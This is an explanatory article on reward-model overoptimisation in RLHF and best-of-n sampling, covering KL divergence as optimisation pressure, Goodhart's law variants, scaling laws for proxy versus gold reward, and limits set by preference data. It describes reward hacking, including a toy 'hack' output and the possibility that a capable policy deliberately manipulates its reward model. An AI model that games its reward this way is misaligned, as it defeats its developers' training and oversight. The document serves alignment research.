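# How much optimisation a reward function can withstand

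## Proxy rewards, optimisation pressure and proxy failure

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an AI system might do, and training or selection pushes the system towards behaviour with higher numbers. Designers can rarely write down or measure in full what they want, which is called the *true reward*. For example, nobody can check every answer a chatbot gives for helpfulness and accuracy. Designers therefore optimise a *proxy reward*, an imperfect signal that is practical to compute. A proxy can track the true reward well among ordinary outputs but badly among the outputs it scores highest, which are the ones optimisation favours. How much optimisation a given proxy can take before this does damage depends partly on empirical facts and partly on what one counts as damage.

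Most of the evidence comes from large language models. Such a model is a *policy*, which means that it gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The *base policy* is the model before anyone optimises the proxy. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a reward for each output, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make better-rewarded outputs more probable. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) bases the reward on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations that people wrote, then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. They fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives a response a single score, to those comparisons and train the policy to raise that score. The usual fit assumes that the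 chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The training objective normally also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the base policy, because a policy that drifts far may exploit the reward model's errors.

*Best-of-n* sampling is a cruder way to optimise that needs no further training of the policy. A developer draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 this is just the base policy, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure. Best-of-n can compete with training. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reports that the best of 64 samples from WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answerer, outperformed the version it had trained by reinforcement learning.

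### Measuring the pressure

The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the optimised policy π from the base policy π₀. For each output y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the outputs that the new policy produces:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Identical policies have a KL of zero. KL is measured in *nats* with natural logarithms and in *bits* with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. OpenAI explains the number with an example in which someone keeps drawing from the base policy until an output lands in some favoured set. The KL is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. One bit of pressure is like accepting only the better half of the outputs, ten bits the best one in 1,024, and ten nats the best one in about 22,000.

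For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, we replace each output by its percentile u on the proxy, so that a draw from the base policy is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL is the average of the logarithm of that density over winning draws. The average of log u over those draws is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n suits only modest amounts of optimisation pressure.

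The derivation assumes that draws never tie. Many papers used the formula without stating this assumption until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The policy can at most return the better output every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound by a different method. The correction matters a good deal for one-word answers but hardly at all for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single output, and δ is minute for a few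 paragraphs of prose.

A more serious problem with KL is that it is not comparable across optimisers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in reward. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without increasing reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats, in tasks such as summarisation, before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. Although the KL distance is the same in both cases, the amount of optimisation is probably different.

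### Three outputs, one of them a hack

An example small enough to solve by hand shows what the pressure does. It comes from Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, an economics paper about whether to build preferences into training or apply them afterwards. A model can give three outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
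| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, and the hack does very well on the spurious feature. Returning the hack is a small example of *reward hacking*, which means getting high proxy reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

This is a very good proxy by ordinary checks. Under the base policy, its correlation with the true value is about 0.88, and it ranks the better of two different randomly drawn outputs higher 92% of the time. It is badly wrong about only one output, which the base policy produces once in fifty draws.

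Gans optimises this proxy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and shows that the expected true value sinks to 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero. Best-of-n, which his paper does not apply to the example, makes the path easier to follow. It returns the mediocre answer only if all n draws are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It returns the hack unless every draw avoids it, so the hack has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The good answer takes the remainder, 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Weighting the true and proxy values by these probabilities gives

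expected true value = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

expected proxy value = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | True value | Proxy value | Actual KL (nats) | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.552 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.587 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.613 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.624 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 19 | 0.741 | 0.626 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.637 | 3.10 | 3.62 |
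| unlimited | 0.400 | 0.640 | 3.91 | unlimited |

Selection helps by quickly removing mediocre answers, whose share falls from 49% to 6% with four draws. It also does harm by finding hacks, but this happens slowly because hacks are rare. The expected true value peaks at n = 4, the *turning point*, and any selection beyond that is *overoptimisation*. From n = 19 onwards, the system does worse than with no optimisation. The proxy value rises throughout, so its curve doesn't show where either point occurs.

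Making the hack rarer delays the peak less than one might expect. If the hack is ten times rarer, with a base probability of 0.002 and the rest split evenly between the other two outputs, the peak moves only from n = 4 to n = 8. The point at which optimisation becomes worse than no optimisation moves much further, from n = 19 to n = 180.

### Four things that "robust" can mean

People who call one reward signal more robust than another may be referring to any of four quantities. The first is the location of the turning point, and the second is how much true reward the system has gained at that point. The third is the *proxy-gold gap*, the amount by which the proxy overstates what optimisation has achieved. (The name comes from experiments in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward, because nobody can measure the real one.) The fourth is the outcome under unlimited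 pressure, which matters to people who worry that nobody will stop an optimiser at the right moment.

The proxy and true values must be on a common scale for the gap between them to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the base policy averages zero, then rescale the scores. This example applies only the shift, so the gap is the proxy's gain since n = 1 minus the true gain. At n = 4 the proxy has gained 0.062 and the true value 0.101, so the gap is negative. It first turns positive at n = 10, when the true value has been falling for six steps. A developer who waited for the proxy to overstate progress would therefore stop too late.

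The four quantities come apart as soon as there is more than one proxy to compare. Here are four proxies for the same three outputs, all under best-of-n:

| Proxy | Scores (good, mediocre, hack) | Turning point | True gain there | Gap at n = 19 | True value, unlimited pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gans's proxy | 0.62, 0.48, 0.64 | n = 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Same, hack inflated | 0.62, 0.48, 6.40 | n = 4 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
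| Favours mediocrity | 0.55, 0.60, 0.40 | n = 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.743 |

The proxy that rewards mediocre answers is useless from the start, since any selection on it lowers the true value. But the output it scores highest is tolerable, and from n = 46 it gives better results than Gans's proxy. The constant proxy does best on every measure except gain, which is zero. Under selection on it, the true value never turns down, the proxy never overstates anything, and unlimited pressure does no harm. An unhackable proxy is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful, so a claim of robustness means little without a report of the gain the proxy produced.

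Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so inflating the hack's score from 0.64 to 6.4 changes only the gap. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the scores. Under that optimiser, the true value for Gans's original proxy peaks at about 0.862, at roughly 0.60 nats, which is higher and further out than the peak under best-of-n. The inflated proxy lowers the true value from the first step. The turning point therefore depends on the proxy, the optimiser and the base policy together, so comparisons that change two of these at once are hard to interpret.

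### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general observation behind this is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote of British monetary policy in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace it to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

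Neither wording distinguishes a shortfall, where the goal improves by less than the measure suggests, from a decline, where the goal gets worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions partly separate the two. They take the expected goal among outputs whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold as far as it will go. The effect is "benign" if the goal still reaches its maximum although the proxy has stopped being informative among the remaining outputs, "weak" if the goal stays bounded below its maximum, and "strong" if it sinks to its minimum. Gans's proxy is a strong case, since 0.4 is the lowest value available. The proxy that favours mediocrity is weak, even though it leaves the system worse off than the base policy, because the definitions consider only where the goal ends up and not where it started.

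Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, ask about mechanisms instead, and distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variant and the hardest to avoid. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for positive noise, and the goal improves less than the proxy does. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. This share stays the same as the proxy rises, so under these assumptions more optimisation always helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, calls this variant the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

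The reassurance depends on the distribution of the error, which determines whether the model yields a shortfall or something worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the proxy as the sum of goal and error, but gives the error a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, so very large errors are rare but not negligible. Among the top-scoring outputs, proxy and goal are then negatively correlated.

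In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Either the proxy was a simplification that worked only in the range people had observed, or the world itself behaves differently at the extreme. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length itself, and optimisation then produces answers so long that length has stopped helping. This variant can cause an actual decline in the goal, and they expect it to account for most of the downturn in their own measurements of reward models. Gans's hack is another example. The proxy is right among the two common outputs but fails on a third that the base policy hardly ever produces. The decline doesn't have to continue indefinitely. In the simplest formula that Manheim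 and Garrabrant give for a regime change, the goal can drop at the boundary and then resume rising with the proxy. *Embedded Agency* points out that such an abrupt change is harder to anticipate than regressional error, which is visible from the start.

*Causal* Goodhart involves intervention, whereas regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection. A proxy and a goal may be correlated because something else causes both, or because the goal causes the proxy, and in either case acting on the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. For example, a teacher who alters the marks raises the scores, but the students learn no more. The basic prediction is a shortfall, and Gao and colleagues say that in their experiments the causal variant would look much like the regressional one. But Manheim and Garrabrant add that an extreme intervention can do less good than a moderate one, and that going further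 can be counterproductive. In their example, someone uses a model of wind speed to site windmills and builds enough of them in one place to change the wind. The goal can therefore decline when the intervention itself disturbs what it was meant to improve.

The *adversarial* variant needs a second agent with its own goals, who knows or guesses what the proxy is and exploits it. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that such an agent can work through any of the other mechanisms, by adding to the noise, steering selection into an extreme region or manipulating the measure directly. The predicted result therefore ranges from a slightly worse shortfall to an outright reversal that leaves things worse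 than at the start. For AI systems, this agent could be the policy itself. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their experiments too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the regularities they had measured may no longer hold once models can.

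## Measuring the turning point of a learned reward model

The table in the three-output example lists every true value, so the turning point can be calculated, but with a real reward model it has to be measured. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to paid labellers' comparisons of summaries, and optimised policies against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm). They varied the strength of the KL penalty to produce policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimised. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and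 eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

The same team compared its reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Under best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only on demonstrations, but agreement dropped to about 50%, or chance level, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

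Collecting human labels at every stage of training is slow and expensive, so *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses a cheaper check. The researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model that supplied the reward gave the higher score. Across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues point out that the two models may share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake will score well on both. The test also measures the gap between the two scores rather than the turning point, since the held-out score can still be rising after it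 falls behind the other.

In OpenAI's experience, the true objective starts to decline after roughly 10 nats of optimisation. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't show how the limit would change with a larger reward model or more data.

### A reward model in place of people

To answer that, Gao and colleagues needed whole curves for many different reward models. Neighbouring points on such a curve differ only slightly in quality, so measuring each point precisely takes many comparisons, which makes human labels prohibitively expensive. They therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used this model as the gold standard and defined its score as the true reward.

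The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It produced pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout.

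Every proxy is smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reused the set-up to test ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They explain that the difference in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and ten draws, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it returned a remark about tornadoes and swirling debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the curves are smooth only because they average over many questions.

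### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R the gold reward gained over the base policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the averaged curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b (α and β in the paper) have separate values for each optimiser and can change with the proxy. In both formulas, a sets how steeply the reward rises with distance d, and b sets the size of a reduction that grows with d. This reduction is proportional to d² under best-of-n and to d log d under reinforcement learning, so it grows faster under best-of-n.

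Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward rose almost linearly with √KL for much of training, and they offer an explanation. For a small change to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because the base policy has not yet been optimised for reward and is therefore unlikely to be at a peak. The gain in reward is then proportional to √KL.

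Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, carry the expansion one term further. They study the policy that multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential of its proxy score, which is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For small KL they show that

gain ≈ A √KL + B KL

This is the best-of-n law with A in place of a and B in place of −b. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and true reward, times the standard deviation of the true reward. B depends on third moments, which describe the skew of the proxy and the quality of outputs whose proxy score is far from average. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, B is zero, which agrees with the earlier result that normally distributed noise causes a shortfall but never a decline.

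Choi and colleagues tested the formula on repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. It predicted gains on held-out items better than the A term alone. They stopped at 0.1 nats, whereas Gao's experiments run to several nats and beyond. Choi and colleagues also state that a negative B doesn't predict an eventual downturn. Given the expansion, the start of the best-of-n curve is unsurprising, but the existence and position of its peak remain empirical findings.

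### Where the curves turn

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the turning point is at

d = a/2b

and substituting this into the law gives a peak reward of a²/4b. (The paper's caption to its plot of predicted peak scores gives a/2b, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the turning point is at

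d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that distance a − b log d is equal to b, and the peak reward is b exp(a/b − 1).

The formulas also imply a point at which further optimisation has cancelled all the earlier gains. Under best-of-n this happens at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the turning point and four times its KL. Under reinforcement learning it happens at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the turning point.

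The following values are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not coefficients from the paper. By Choi's formula, a = 1 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7 between proxy and gold rewards.

| Optimiser | a | b | KL at turning point (nats) | Peak reward | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 1.56 | 39 |
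| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 70 | 2.68 | 518 |

In the second row for each optimiser, b is one fifth smaller. For best-of-n, this raises the peak by a quarter, but reaching it takes about 47,000 draws per prompt instead of 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the same reduction in b moves the turning point to 3.5 times the KL and raises the peak by about half, because the turning point depends exponentially on a/b. A modest improvement in a reward model can therefore allow much more training before the turning point, but a small error in the estimate of b also makes the predicted turning point far off.

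With these numbers, best-of-n could not realistically do worse than the base policy, since that would take 25 nats (some 200 billion draws), but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

### How well the laws predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the new measurements accurately. This was a harder test than fitting data they already had, because a formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves.

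The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. Gao et al. fitted it to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they chose its form after seeing the complete runs. The law also can't hold near the base policy, where log d approaches minus infinity and the slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but they found that it extrapolated substantially worse.

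They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. Its plot against d looks nearly straight, but a straight line predicted the score poorly. This is inconvenient for a developer without a gold model, who can see only the proxy score.

### What moves the turning point

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's number of parameters, roughly along logarithmic trends. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of a fits all the proxies, so a larger reward model helps only by lowering b. Gao and colleagues interpret b mainly as a measure of extremal Goodhart, the failure of the proxy on outputs unlike those it was trained on. They therefore interpret the steady decline in b as a steady gain in robustness. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed near chance and did not fit the trend.

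More preference data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no similarly clear trend. (The next section covers a law for data size proposed in later work.) Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. Average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

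Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same proxy, and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly identical. This is surprising, because one would expect a more capable policy to find a reward model's flaws faster. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but it started from a higher gold score. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they rest on only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a trend that two sizes cannot reveal.

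Gao and colleagues found that, across a range of KL penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty did not produce a better policy at any given distance, contrary to a common reason for using one. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, so it widened the proxy-gold gap without any measurable benefit. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

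### Finding a common scale for pressure

KL gives clean trends within best-of-n sampling and within reinforcement learning, but it is a poor scale for comparing them because they move the policy in different ways. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that movement may be unrelated to reward.

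Suppose a base policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to leave it always using "Sure". This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the base policy and improves nothing. Nine independent habits of this kind add 6.2 nats, more than the KL of the best of 1,000 samples. Now suppose another base policy refuses half of all reasonable requests, and training stops it from refusing any. That also adds 0.69 nats, but it makes the product much more useful. Best-of-n selects only on the proxy score, so it picks up such habits only if they happen to go with a higher score.

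Comparing the two optimisers at equal KL therefore makes reinforcement learning look more robust than it is. It uses KL less efficiently, so both its gains and its losses appear at higher KL.

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as an alternative axis, since both methods optimise it. The curves for the two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher.

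Proxy reward is hard to compare across reward models, because a point on one model's scale may not be equivalent to a point on another's, even after recentring and rescaling. The earlier example of the inflated hack is an extreme case, where a single score stretches the axis tenfold without changing any of best-of-n's choices. Proxy reward is therefore better suited to comparing optimisers on one reward model, and KL to comparing reward models under one optimiser. Neither is much use when both the reward model and the optimiser change.

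### Retraining the reward model along the way

Developers can update the reward model during training. Bai and colleagues retrained theirs roughly once a week on new human comparisons of outputs from their latest policies, then trained new policies against it. The reinforcement learning law gives an estimate of how much this should help.

Suppose the total distance d is divided into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round covers a distance of d/k, and if it obeys the same law it adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). The sum over k rounds is

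R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Over the same total distance d, k rounds gain b d log k more than a single round. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round to its turning point at d = 4.48 yields 1.79, while four rounds over the same distance yield 4.28. Retraining does not change the a term, so on Gao's interpretation it does not reduce regressional Goodhart, the selection of outputs that score well because of noise.

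The derivation assumes that distances add up from round to round. Gao and colleagues justify this by the way KL grows within a single run, and it is reasonable if successive rounds push the policy in much the same direction. Rounds that pushed in unrelated directions would move the policy less far in total. Gao and colleagues also say that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k. There must be a maximum because, for a fixed total distance, the predicted reward grows without limit as the rounds become shorter, since every new round starts on the impossibly steep first stretch of the curve.

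Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if rewards under the base policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy at a KL of K can gain more than σ√(2K). In the illustrative case this ceiling is 6.34, and the retraining formula exceeds it at k = 13.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also assumes a and b stay the same in every round. Measurements by Bai and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their final reward model picked the better response 74% of the time among outputs from their early models, 70% among outputs that had passed a best-of-n filter, and 67% among outputs from the retrained policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, so the signal may well be worse in later rounds.

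Retraining helped in practice. Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two policies, each with a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons. One policy's comparisons all came from early models, while the other's came in equal parts from early models, filtered outputs and retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data. This supports collecting new labels on the updated policy's outputs, but it doesn't test the logarithm in the formula.

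### How far the measurement reaches

Gao's curves describe the gap between a small reward model and a large one, the gold model. By design, the experiment leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want. The riddle about holes and water shows that this second gap matters. The gold model had scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. At 30,000 draws, best-of-n returned a definition of a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, so the measured "true reward" rose even though the answer was now wrong.

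Two features of the set-up probably make the measured turning points overstate how much optimisation a proxy can withstand. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and a family of pretrained models, so they may miss the same problems, and the gold score can't reflect damage that the gold model doesn't detect. The labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

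Gao and colleagues think it plausible that adversarial Goodhart, which was beyond these models, could arrive with an abrupt change that breaks the trends. A smooth curve fitted beforehand would not predict that change. The models are also old, all from the GPT-3 generation. Nearly all the measurements come from a single collection of prompts, although the team saw visually similar results with WebGPT.

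Newer work has repeated parts of the experiment. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fits Gao's curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues rebuilt the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, and best-of-n up to 8,192 draws, or about 8 nats. They mainly studied how the peak gold reward grows with the amount of data, and Gao's design worked well for that. However, they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the base policy instead of training policies with it, so their study does not test Gao's reinforcement learning law on newer models.

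In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their proxies are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one, some of them after writing out their reasoning, and a 32-billion-parameter judge serves as the gold standard. They measure quality by Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins and losses as in chess. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained to assess stories, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge, which was worse at assessing stories, peaked lower but had a rating of 542 at the same step.

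Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, although the pattern was less regular for judges that reason before rating. This agrees with Gao's finding on proxy size. Raychev and colleagues track ratings over training steps rather than reward over KL, so their results confirm the rise and fall but neither formula. Their gold judge agrees with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Its agreement with readers on the output of a heavily optimised policy is unknown.

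## How the amount of preference data sets the limit

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a reward model more robust, but their work gave no formula for the effect of data that was as clean as the one for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. They conclude that the useful KL, the amount of optimisation pressure that M comparisons can support, grows only with the logarithm of M.

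### The model and its ceiling

Their model has a fixed stock of possible responses. The true rewards of these responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is relevant with probability p, whatever its reward, and a policy must choose among the relevant ones. The base policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The designer picks M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards and learns which response in each pair is better. The optimised policy may use these labels in any way, provided that its KL from the base policy is at most K. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

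gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

There are two separate ceilings here, one for the KL budget and one for the data, and the lower one applies.

The KL ceiling follows from a standard inequality. For any function f of the output, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the old one. Let f be t times the reward's excess over μ, for some positive t. With normally distributed rewards, the logarithm is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

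gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the same ceiling for any reward whose tails under the base policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and points out that no algorithm can beat it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain in the optimised reward under a KL penalty depends on both the KL from the new policy to the old and the KL from the old to the new. If the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by exp(β × reward), the gain is the sum of the two KLs divided by β. For a normally distributed reward, both KLs equal β²σ²/2, so the gain is βσ². This equals σ√(2K), so the ceiling is attainable.

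M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. The best the policy can do is therefore to find the best relevant response among those the designer compared. The highest of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Setting N = 1 + 2pM gives the data ceiling, where the 1 accounts for the option of ignoring the comparisons.

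*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) helps to explain why M labels, which can carry up to M bits, are worth so little. It considers an analyst who computes many noisy estimates and reports one of them. On average, the reported figure overstates the truth by at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information in nats between the estimates and the choice of which one to report, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the estimates. An analyst who reports the largest of m independent estimates, all of the same true value, uses log m nats. The same arithmetic applies to the policy in Aouad's model, although that policy selects on real differences in reward instead of noise. However many bits the labels carry, the policy uses them only to pick one response out of at most 2M, which takes at most log 2M nats.

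### What more comparisons buy

When p = 1, every response is relevant to every prompt. The data ceiling is then about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times the data raises the ceiling by about 37%. Each further standard deviation takes more data than the last, and raising the ceiling from 5.2σ to 6.2σ would take nearly 290 times as many comparisons.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) lists reward models trained on 80,000, more than 2.4 million and 15 million preference examples, which gives an idea of realistic dataset sizes. The table also shows the formula's results for these sizes and for a case in which only one response in a hundred is relevant.

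| Comparisons | Useful KL, p = 1 (nats) | Ceiling, p = 1 | Useful KL, p = 0.01 (nats) | Ceiling, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8σ | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 80,000 | 12.0 | 4.9σ | 7.4 | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 2.4 million | 15.4 | 5.5σ | 10.8 | 4.6σ |
| 15 million | 17.2 | 5.9σ | 12.6 | 5.0σ |

When fewer responses are relevant, the limit is lower but extra data raises it faster. At p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by 84%.

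The "useful KL" columns give the point where the two ceilings meet, K = log(1 + 2pM). A policy below this KL hasn't moved far enough to exploit all the data, and moving further than this cannot raise the ceiling. Because this point grows like log M, a developer should add about 2.3 nats to the KL budget for every tenfold increase in data. For best-of-n, whose KL is roughly log n − 1, the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

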